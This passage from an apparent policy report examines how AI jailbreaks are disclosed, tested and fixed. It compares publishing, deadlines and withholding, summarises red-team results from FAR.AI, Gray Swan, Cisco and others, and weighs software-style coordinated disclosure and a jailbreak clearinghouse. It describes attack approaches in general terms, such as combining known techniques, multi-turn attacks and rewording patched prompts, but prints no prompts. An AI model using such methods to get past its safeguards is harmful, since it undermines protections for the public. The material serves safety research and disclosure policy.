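Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that more effort should go into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI. This would be useful for open-weight models because it doesn't depend on the vendor fixing anything, but the people misusing them would also be harder to identify. Anthropic recently reported disrupting attempts to use one of its models to support the development of biological weapons, and a company that hosts its own model can look for such attempts in its records. When someone runs a private copy of Kimi, no vendor has records of the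 conversations, so investigators would need other evidence, such as an order for laboratory supplies.

### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

On 24 July 2026, six weeks after claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator reportedly claimed to have a single jailbreak that worked on every leading model. No vendor or independent tester appears to have confirmed this by December 2026, and no fix is known to have followed. It is unclear whether he showed the technique to any vendor privately.

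Pliny's claim could be true, since one of the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 notice worked on eight companies' services. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard attacks, so a technique that completely unlocked both would have been unusually strong. Even if Pliny's jailbreak worked on every model, it may have unlocked only some kinds of requests.

Someone who wants to withhold a jailbreak can still prove that it exists. The finder could arrange a demonstration with a body such as AISI. The testers would choose the questions and the models, the finder would enter the prompts, and the testers would see only the answers. If the answers are detailed and correct across several subjects and vendors, the testers can confirm the claim without learning the technique. Vendors that keep records of prompts would still have a copy, so the demonstration would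 effectively report the jailbreak to them.

The finder can give a weaker kind of proof without a partner. They put the prompt and some random text through a standard program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and publish only the hash. Nobody can realistically work back from the hash to the prompt. If the finder later releases the prompt and the random text, anyone can run the same program and check that the hashes match. This proves that the finder had the prompt when the hash was published. It doesn't prove that the prompt worked then, because the vendors may have changed their models by the time other people can try it.

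In phone security, people were able to judge one public jailbreak claim without the details. (Jailbreaking a phone means removing the manufacturer's restrictions on what it can run.) iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that researchers from the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris in October but published no technical details. On 26 October Apple released an update that fixed most of the flaws involved, according to one of the researchers, and credited Calif with finding them. An audience had seen the jailbreak work and Apple had evidently received enough information to fix it, but neither is known to be true of the jailbreak Pliny announced.

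### Publish, wait or withhold

A researcher whose report goes unanswered has to decide what to do with a working jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many jailbreakers simply post theirs on X. The case for publishing the method at once depends on three premises:

1. The vendor won't fix the jailbreak soon if it hears about it privately.
2. It will fix the jailbreak once the method is public.
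3. Attackers will do less harm between publication and the fix than they would have done if the jailbreak had stayed unfixed for longer.

The Grok and Kimi cases give some support to the first premise, though silence doesn't prove that nothing was fixed. Moonshot's response to the BBC supports the second only weakly, because the company talked to Mindgard but didn't announce a fix. The third is the most doubtful, because anyone can copy a published prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, so some dangerous people are already looking for jailbreaks. When a jailbreak is published, other affected vendors learn about it at the same time as attackers.

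Researchers who set a deadline before publishing assume that a reasonable vendor can make a fix in that time, that the threat of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and that few attackers will find the technique on their own first. Other vendors benefit only if the finder or a coordinator tells them too, preferably on the same day. The threat works because the researcher might carry it out, but if the deadline passes with no fix, publishing the full method exposes everyone to an attack that still works.

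Withholding the method indefinitely makes sense if the prompt would help attackers a lot and they are unlikely to find it, or something equally good, on their own. But attackers often can find an equally good one. In two of the four models it tested, FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks by combining simple, public techniques. Keeping one more secret barely slows an attacker on those models. Withholding is more useful for a well-defended model, but it puts no pressure on the vendor. If the finder tells nobody, no vendor can fix the weakness.

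An example with invented numbers shows how these choices compare. Suppose a jailbreak causes 1 unit of harm a day while only a few people know it, 20 a day once the method is public, and 2 a day if people know that it exists but not how it works. A vendor that acts on the report fixes the jailbreak in 18 days. A vendor that ignores the report removes the jailbreak only by chance, when it replaces the model after 180 days. Assume for now that publishing anything about an unfixed jailbreak always gets the vendor to act.

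| Researcher's choice | Total harm if the vendor acts on private reports | Total harm if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method at once | 360 | 360 |
| Report privately, publish the method after 45 days | 18 | 405 |
| Report privately, publish only the jailbreak's existence after 45 days | 18 | 81 |
| Report privately, never publish | 18 | 180 |
| Tell nobody | 180 | 180 |

With these numbers, waiting 45 days before publishing the method is better than publishing at once if the vendor has more than about a 12% chance of acting on the private report. A researcher who thinks the vendor will probably ignore the report can therefore still have good reason to give it a deadline.

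Publishing only the jailbreak's existence does best in the last column, but only if the vendor responds to the publicity. If the vendor ignores the announcement too, the total rises to 45 + 2 × 135, or 315, which is worse than saying nothing. The announcement has to produce a fix more than about 58% of the time to be worthwhile, so it matters whether a journalist takes up the story and asks about the fix as well as the jailbreak. An announcement from someone who has told the vendors nothing is worse still, at 2 × 180, or 360, because the vendors don't know what to fix.

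The table leaves out how one case affects the next. A vendor that has seen an ignored report end up in the news may answer the next report sooner, and that benefit could outweigh some extra harm now. Vendors' behaviour affects researchers too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn about what happens when vendors make legal threats or break promises, citing an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

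It also assumes that a fix ends the harm, which isn't true of downloaded models. If someone publishes a working prompt for Kimi K2.6, it will still work on private copies for as long as people keep them, whatever the deadline. An embargo still gives Moonshot and other hosts time to protect their services. After the embargo, a researcher could publish the results, the dates and the vendor's response, and give the prompts only to hosts and testers who need them to check a fix.

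## Whether outside testing increases after a report: GPT-5, Grok 4 and later models

Publishing a jailbreak may lead other people to test the same model. The vendor would then learn about more weaknesses, and so would attackers. Models would also be harder to compare, because one with a famous jailbreak would collect more reports than an equally weak one that nobody had written about. Testers might instead lose interest in a model once somebody else has jailbroken it, because being first brings most of the publicity.

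### Two launches in 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*, the security company NeuralTrust jailbroke it two days later by combining two known techniques. One was NeuralTrust's own, made public on 23 June, and Microsoft had described the other in April 2024. The combination succeeded in 30% to 67% of attempts, depending on the subject. SecurityWeek didn't report any response from xAI.

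OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. NeuralTrust reused its June technique in a different combination. Tenable, another security company, used a method similar to Microsoft's and needed four prompts. A third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6%, which rose to 57.1% when SPLX added basic safety instructions. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the company was continually improving its safeguards against jailbreaks, but didn't mention a fix for any of these jailbreaks.

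Three reports in one day don't show that one report led to another. SPLX probably had most of its 1,000 scenarios ready beforehand, because they would be hard to write in a day. NeuralTrust tested both GPT-5 and Grok 4 within days of their release, using a method it already had. These companies also sell security services, and jailbreaks of new models get more press than jailbreaks of older ones. They would probably have tested GPT-5 that week even if nobody else had reported anything.

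OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5 followed in September, but the August reports probably didn't prompt it, because the company had already run one for ChatGPT Agent.

Shortly after Grok 4.5 was released on 8 July 2026, a public tester presented evidence of a jailbreak, according to the security vendor Penligent. FAR.AI tested the model the following week. It had already tested Grok 4.3 for the same project and added Grok 4.5 because it was newer, so the public claim doesn't explain the test.

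### How bug bounty hunters spread their effort

Better evidence about launches comes from ordinary software. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne and found that new programmes drew researchers away from older ones. The probability of finding a bug fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme's launch. At that rate, the probability in the tenth week would be about 40% of that in the first. The probability fell even though bugs found later earned higher rewards on average.

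If people who test AI models behave the same way, outside testing should be heaviest just after a release and then decline, whether or not anyone publishes a jailbreak. A report published during the decline could bring in new testers while the total still fell. Someone who looked only at the total would then wrongly conclude that the report had no effect or had discouraged testing.

The comparison with AI is loose. Bounty hunters normally get paid only for flaws nobody has reported before, so they have a financial reason to move on. Many jailbreakers work for publicity or enjoyment, and can get both by improving on someone else's method, as the DAN users did in 2023. Maillart and colleagues' result also concerns the launch of a programme, not the publication of a flaw.

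### Counting tests before and after a report

Nobody appears to have published a count of outside tests of an AI model before and after a jailbreak report, so the claim that reports attract testers is unproven.

To test it, a researcher could follow two similar models, only one of which has a published jailbreak. The numbers here are invented.

| | Outside reports a week, before | Outside reports a week, after | Increase |
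|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a published jailbreak | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Comparable model without one | 9 | 15 | 6 |

The second model's increase is an estimate of how much reports would have risen anyway, for example because more people had taken up red-teaming. Subtracting it from the first model's increase leaves an effect of 6 reports a week. This works only if both models would have gained the same number of reports without the jailbreak, which is more believable if their counts had risen and fallen together for months beforehand.

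Chance could still produce a difference of 6. If reports arrive independently, the 95% margin for one week before and one week after is 1.96 × √(10 + 22 + 9 + 15), or about 15 either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 9 to a rise of 21. With the same weekly averages over 12 weeks on each side, the margin would be about 4, and the range would narrow to a rise of between 2 and 10. Real reports tend to come in bursts, so the researcher would need more than 12 weeks on each side, and preferably many pairs of models.

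The report can also affect the comparison model. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes how Mindgard found that an image jailbreak for ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Anyone comparing ChatGPT with Grok would have counted that test as background. In the invented example, if 3 of the second model's 6 extra reports came from people trying the first model's jailbreak on it, its increase without them would have been 3, and the real effect would be 9 a week instead of 6.

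The number of published reports is also a poor measure of testing effort, because people rarely publish failed attempts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took the team about five hours. Someone who gave up on that model after four hours would probably not appear in any count. A well-defended model could therefore get more testing than a weak one and still produce fewer reports. Reposts, by contrast, inflate the count, because many accounts may share the same jailbreak.

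Vendors could better estimate how much effort goes into outside testing by counting the accounts that appear to be probing their safeguards each week. Separating researchers from attackers would be difficult, but even a combined count would help.

The researcher would also have to decide what counts as an effect of the report. Anthropic opened a public reporting programme for Fable 5 after Amazon's report, and any tests that came through it were partly a result of that report. But those testers may have come because Anthropic invited them, and might otherwise have ignored the jailbreak.

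Grok 4 and GPT-5 are unsuitable for comparing outside testing before and after a report because their jailbreaks came so soon after release. Grok 4 had been out for only two days, and GPT-5 for less than one. A jailbreak that first appears months after a model's release would be much more useful.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Some outside testing now follows a fixed programme. FAR.AI runs the same attacks on every model it selects, whether or not anyone has reported a jailbreak. Its results can't be used to show that reports lead to more outside testing, but they are easier to compare across models than separate reports are.

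*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies. The team divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. A program combined these at random to make some attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together others. The team also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking.

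Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the attacks down in three rounds, separately for each model and subject:

1. The team tried each attack on 8 requests and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 different requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. It tried the survivors on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

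| Model | Week of testing (2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

About one random attack in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, compared with one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they're more useful for comparing models than as real prices. For the two models with no successes, the cost is a statistical lower limit, because finding none in 1,000 random attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

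The counts of successful attacks on the weaker models are probably too low. An AI model graded the answers, and when the team compared its grades with human judgments of 600 responses, the model had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. Neither the AI nor the human graders checked whether the answers were scientifically correct.

FAR.AI also chose its attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's answers. Cisco tested 15 closed models differently, using both single-message attacks and attacks spread over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the longer attacks often changed the models' ranking. They succeeded up to 88% of the time on one version of Grok. On Anthropic's Claude models, only a few per cent of single-message attacks succeeded,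 compared with 11% to 16% of the longer ones. These models were earlier than Fable 5, but longer attacks might succeed more often on it too.

Researchers could use FAR.AI's results, published on 29 July, to test whether reports attract testers. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in GPT-5.5, and both models had been public for about a month or more by then. Researchers could count other people's tests of each model in the weeks before and after publication, though no one seems to have done this. The main difficulty is that GPT-5.6 Sol had come out by mid-July and may have drawn testers away from GPT-5.5, which would make the effect on Gemini look bigger than it was.

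### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched a larger programme in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and 17 sets of tests, and the company says it runs the tests on each new release. Two of the sets measure how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards for chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed 5.7% and 6.2% of the time. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that vendors can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions.

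Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. The success rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

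The competitors don't know which model they are attacking, so they can't concentrate on one they've read about. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the number of attempts on each model can't show whether a public report attracted more attacks on it.

With a small change, however, Gray Swan could test this better than anyone comparing weekly counts. In one round, it could show all the competitors the models' names and tell a random half that someone had recently jailbroken one of the models. If that half then made many more attempts on that model, the news must have been the reason, because the groups would otherwise be alike. The result would apply most directly to people competing for prizes, and it wouldn't show whether a report brings in people who weren't already testing models.

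Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan provides security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. Nothing suggests that the results are biased, but a similar ranking from a group without such ties would be reassuring.

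### Whether vendors changed anything after the results

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its report before publishing, so they could have started fixing the problems before 29 July. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied publicly that the report wasn't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He also said Google was constantly improving its safeguards. Anthropic credited its good result to sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a journalist's request for comment. None of the four companies is known to have announced a specific change because of the results.

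SpaceXAI may have made a fix to Grok 4.3 without announcing it. The security company F5 publishes a monthly index of how well models resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections, where higher scores are better. In July, F5 Labs (2026) scored Grok 4.3 at 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models. In August, F5 scored the same model at 70.28. FAR.AI had shared its findings about Grok between the two scores or shortly before them, so the timing is consistent with a fix.

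F5 may instead have changed its attacks or settings. Cisco found that just turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success of multi-message attacks by more than 40 percentage points. Also, SpaceXAI's flagship, Grok 4.5, scored only 45.20 in August, and it would be odd for the company to fix an old model but not its flagship.

SpaceXAI's newer models have done better. A later table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives Grok 4.7 High a score of 93.31, close to the best Claude and GPT models, but this doesn't show that anyone fixed the jailbreaks FAR.AI had found in Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues found mixed results when they compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four subjects they produced about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

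Nobody appears to have published a rerun of FAR.AI's attacks on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, which means testing new models. To find out whether vendors respond to its reports, it would also have to retest the old models while they're still available. This would take little work compared with the original study, because FAR.AI already knows which attacks worked and could skip the first two rounds.

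The limited evidence suggests that vendors tend to block the wording of a known jailbreak more reliably than the method. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public prompts they used because they expected vendors to have patched the exact wording. The rewritten attacks still worked hundreds of times on two of the four models. Landymore reports in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University similarly found that known techniques still worked on leading chatbots months after their discovery. NeuralTrust's technique had been public for 45 days when GPT-5 came out, and a version of it still worked.

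Gray Swan's results are too recent to show whether vendors will act on them. Gray Swan could find out by repeating its chemical and biological tests on the same models in a few months and publishing the date and settings of each run.

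## How the norms compare with those for software vulnerabilities

Unanswered reports and unannounced fixes were once common in ordinary software too. Software companies and security researchers argued for years about when to publish flaws, and most eventually accepted coordinated disclosure. People who want better handling of jailbreaks usually propose copying that system. Some parts would transfer easily, but others rely on features of software that a hosted model lacks.

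### From full disclosure to deadlines

Supporters of full disclosure published everything about a flaw as soon as they found it, because they thought vendors would otherwise do nothing. Vendors wanted finders to report privately and stay silent until a patch was ready. *The Hidden Harm of Silent Patches* (2022), from the security company Rapid7, describes how private reports often sat unread for a long time, and then the finder's exploit stopped working, with no credit or explanation. Early jailbreakers of ChatGPT had much the same experience.

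In 2000, the year CERT/CC set its 45-day limit, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave duties to both researchers and vendors. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* notes that vendors could also use it against researchers who published without allowing time for a patch. In 2009, three well-known researchers started a movement called "No More Free Bugs" to protest against vendors expecting their help for free.

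The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the vendors. It originally kept each flaw secret until the vendor had patched it. According to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*, this left ZDI with about 120 reported flaws that vendors hadn't fixed, some three years old. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* (2010) reports that ZDI thought some vendors had become too comfortable, so in August 2010 it gave vendors six months to patch a reported flaw. If they missed the deadline, ZDI would publish a limited advisory with enough information for customers to reduce their risk.

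ZDI has since cut the limit to 120 days. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the 90 days to seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

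Vendors and researchers also needed a common name for each flaw. In 1999, the US non-profit MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the current process. An authorised issuer, which may be the vendor itself, reserves a number when it accepts a report or confirms the flaw. It publishes the record once the flaw is public, usually with a fix. If the vendor doesn't respond, the finder can get a number from an independent issuer and publish anyway, so a vendor can't keep a flaw out of the public record just by ignoring the report.

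### How well the system works

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, examined a sample of 1,417 ZDI advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days, just inside ZDI's current deadline. These figures cover only the flaws that vendors fixed. In the year when the median was 119 days, about half of the fixes took at least that long, so many vendors must have finished close to the deadline or after it. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that covers only 28 cases.

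Some vendors are much faster. In 2026, Google's Chrome team fixed vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak in 18 days, but the government had taken the model offline, so fixes for other jailbreaks may well take longer.

Vendors now usually release a fix before the flaw becomes public, at least in one well-studied area. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) studied four types of flaw in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Each year, at most 17% of the patches with known dates came out after the public advisory. In 2026, 90% came out during the 30 days before it. The share of advisories with no recorded patch fell from 44% in 2021 to 6% in 2026.

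Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A hypothetical vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw is secret would have a median wait of about 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the median would fall to about 27 days. People don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of the effect may come from differences between the flaws.

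A deadline may also speed up patches. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) found strong evidence that ZDI's original six-month deadline sped them up, and indirect evidence that 45 or 60 days might be impractical. In ZDI's *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (2022), Gorenc writes that the later cut to 120 days also reduced the time vendors took.

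Publishing a working attack may be different from publishing the existence of a flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute study of 473 flaws. The study found that when someone released exploit code before a patch was available, criminals got a head start and companies showed no extra urgency about fixing the problem. Releasing exploit code is probably the closer comparison for a jailbreak posted on X, because the prompt is already a working attack.

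### The two fields compared

| | Ordinary software | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | The same input usually triggers the flaw every time | The same prompt may work only some of the time, and the model may change before anyone checks |
| Completeness of the fix | A patch usually removes the flaw | A fix usually lowers the success rate, and rewording may raise it again |
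| Who must install the fix | Users or their IT staff | Nobody, because the vendor changes the model for everyone |
| Identifiers | A CVE number, which finders can get without the vendor's help | Usually none |
| Deadlines | Commonly 45 to 120 days | Usually none, and confidential bounties can forbid publication indefinitely |
| Public advisories | Common, often on the day of the fix | Rare |
| Transfer between vendors | Mostly through shared code, which people can trace | Through similar weaknesses, which people can usually find only by testing |
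| Legal protection | Many policies promise not to sue, and the US Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith researchers | Often unclear, because many policies exclude jailbreaks |

Hosted models have a clear advantage over other software in installing fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' computers in large organisations. Companies that build on other people's code can be just as slow. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products that isolate AI-generated code from the rest of a computer. Fixes for the underlying engines were generally ready on the day of disclosure, but the products took from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt them. An open-weight model such as Kimi K2.6 has the same problem, since each host has to install any corrected version.

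A jailbreak that works on several vendors' models is harder to deal with than a software flaw that affects several vendors. After Log4Shell became public, a company could search its systems for the faulty component. There is no list of models that share a weakness to a jailbreak, so a coordinator has to test each model or ask every vendor to do it.

### Quiet fixes in software

Software developers also fix some flaws silently, so the difference in openness between software companies and AI vendors is smaller than usually claimed. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined 832 flaws in Maven, a system for distributing Java code, and classed 361 of the fixes (43%) as silent. All of these flaws have CVE numbers, so the count excludes fixes that nobody ever made public. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*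 (2025) also describes flaws that get a CVE number late or never.

Some of this silence is deliberate. *Fixseeker* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting silent fixes, explains that disclosure guidelines advise developers not to mention security in the notes attached to a code change. Anyone can read open-source changes before users have installed the update, so an obvious label would help attackers. A public advisory is supposed to follow later. OpenAI also made its 2023 fixes quietly, but no advisory followed.

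Quiet fixes also hide less in software than in AI models. SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers* points out that a patch is no longer secret once it ships, because anyone with the right tools can compare the old and new files. AI has made this easier. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours.

Outsiders can see a hosted model's replies, but they have no files to compare before and after a fix, as they would with patched software. Keeping quiet about a jailbreak fix is therefore more protective than keeping quiet about a software patch, but customers and researchers can't inspect the change either.

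### Whether coordinated disclosure suits jailbreaks

Google and other vendors have given several reasons for treating jailbreaks differently. Put together, they make this argument:

1. A jailbreak works only some of the time, so a vendor can't confirm a report or a fix as it would with software.
2. Anyone can reword a jailbreak, so a fix leaves the weakness in place.
3. Vendors may never be able to fix jailbreaks completely, so an embargo that lasts until the fix would never end.
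4. Coordinated disclosure therefore doesn't suit jailbreaks.

Vendors can deal with unreliable attacks by repeating the test. If a technique works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. Checking a fix takes more attempts, because a tester needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Software has unreliable flaws too, such as race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events.

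Rewording an attack to get around a fix is a bigger problem for AI models than for software, but software patches also fail. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the flaw. Afonso and colleagues found 94 advisories where the original exploit still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of those advisories may have named the wrong version, but two packages, each with at least 500,000 downloads a week, were still vulnerable in their latest releases. In 2026, 45% of the advisories concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package, although one AI agent, OpenClaw, accounted for many of these.

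The difference between jailbreak fixes and software patches is still large. In 2023, light rewording was enough to make the best of the old jailbreaks work again on GPT-3.5, and few software patches are that easy to get around.

ZDI's policy on faulty patches would be useful for jailbreaks too. Since 2022, it has given vendors 30, 60 or 90 days to correct an incomplete fix, depending on severity and how much protection the fix offers. An AI vendor could get a shorter deadline if the finder shows that lightly rewording the prompt defeats its fix. But somebody would have to decide when a reworded prompt counts as a new jailbreak.

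Jailbreak disclosure could have deadlines even if jailbreaks can't be fully fixed, which is plausible. Project Zero publishes after 90 days whether or not the vendor has a fix. For a jailbreak, the embargo could end on a set date, or earlier if the jailbreak's success rate falls below an agreed level on a test that includes reworded versions of the prompt.

Deciding what the finder should publish is harder. A software advisory lets customers install a patch or switch off the affected feature, but someone who reads about a jailbreak of a hosted model usually has nothing to install. Publication can still warn other vendors, inform businesses that build on the model and show how long the vendor took to respond. The finder can do most of this without revealing the method.

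Coordinated disclosure also assumes that nobody else will find the flaw during the embargo. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held software flaws each year. AI may be making rediscovery more common. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

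The assumption already fails for weakly protected models such as Grok 4.5, where an attacker can easily find another universal jailbreak. Shorter embargoes would make sense for jailbreaks that others could easily find.

### Flaw reports and a coordination centre

In *Position*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists in software security, law and policy to propose three changes: standard flaw reports with rules for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbours, and better infrastructure for distributing reports.

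Longpre and Appel write in their summary of the paper that a report would identify the system, record when the finder tested it, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. For harmful answers, it would also state how often they appear. A vendor trying to reproduce an unreliable jailbreak could then compare its own success rate with the finder's.

The programmes the paper proposes would let finders stay anonymous while they answer the vendor's questions, which an ordinary email address doesn't support well. Vendors would promise not to take legal action unless they had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. They would also pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

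A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear later, and for sensitive flaws the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. FLARE-AI, which came out of related work, now provides the standard report and some of the routing, but it doesn't set delays.

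### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse specifically for jailbreaks, which would do more than a routing service. A report would go through these steps:

1. The finder submits the jailbreak at any time of year, after an identity check.
2. The clearinghouse grades it against a published scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.
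4. It helps vendors share fixes, for example by securely hosting examples that they can use to train classifiers.
5. After the embargo, it helps the finder publish, with credit and a bounty paid for by the participating vendors.

The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Outsiders have lacked these figures in nearly every case since 2022. A vendor could no longer look safe just by keeping its reports secret.

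Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest changes that vendors could make before a clearinghouse exists. Finders could appeal to an independent expert if they disagreed with a vendor's severity rating. If the vendor overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would count in published statistics. Current rating schemes don't appear to give finders the right to challenge a score.

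### Objections to the proposals

A clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. It could reduce the risk by encrypting each prompt so that only the affected vendors could read it, and keeping only a summary. But its graders would need to see the prompt at some point, and any shared set of training examples would be a target for as long as it existed.

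The two proposals also conflict over anonymity. Longpre and Appel want finders to be able to report without giving their names, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want identity checks. Checks make sense if the clearinghouse pays people or gives them dangerous material, but someone who only wants to hand over a jailbreak could reasonably stay anonymous.

Vendors would pay for the bounties, and one unhappy with its ratings could threaten to leave. Public funding or a fixed contribution set in advance would weaken that threat, but neither would make an unwilling vendor act on a report. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) can at least publish a vulnerability when a software company ignores its report, but a clearinghouse might not be able to safely publish much about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

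Volume could be another difficulty. Lbath and colleagues compared how often developers fixed software flaws that reached them in different ways:

| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic's AI findings, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
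| Anthropic's AI findings, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The method of reporting doesn't necessarily explain the gap, because the flaws differed in age, severity and type, and many of Anthropic's reports were recent. But the figures suggest that sending vendors a huge number of reports may achieve little. A clearinghouse that grouped FAR.AI's hundreds of Grok 4.5 jailbreaks into a few techniques would be much more useful than one that forwarded them all.

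Some vendors may object to telling governments at the same time, because they might fear a forced withdrawal like Fable 5's. But governments might be less likely to overreact if each report came with an independent severity rating.

Coordination can also be slow. If one vendor fixes a shared jailbreak in 18 days and another needs 90, the finder has to either wait for the slower vendor or publish early and expose that vendor's users. Software coordinators have the same problem, which is one reason they set a common deadline.

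CERT/CC might be able to coordinate jailbreak reports as well. It already has the contacts, the procedure and decades of experience, and extending it would probably be quicker than starting a new organisation. But it would need biologists and chemists to judge some of the models' answers, and a routine for retesting hosted models after a fix.

### What the law requires

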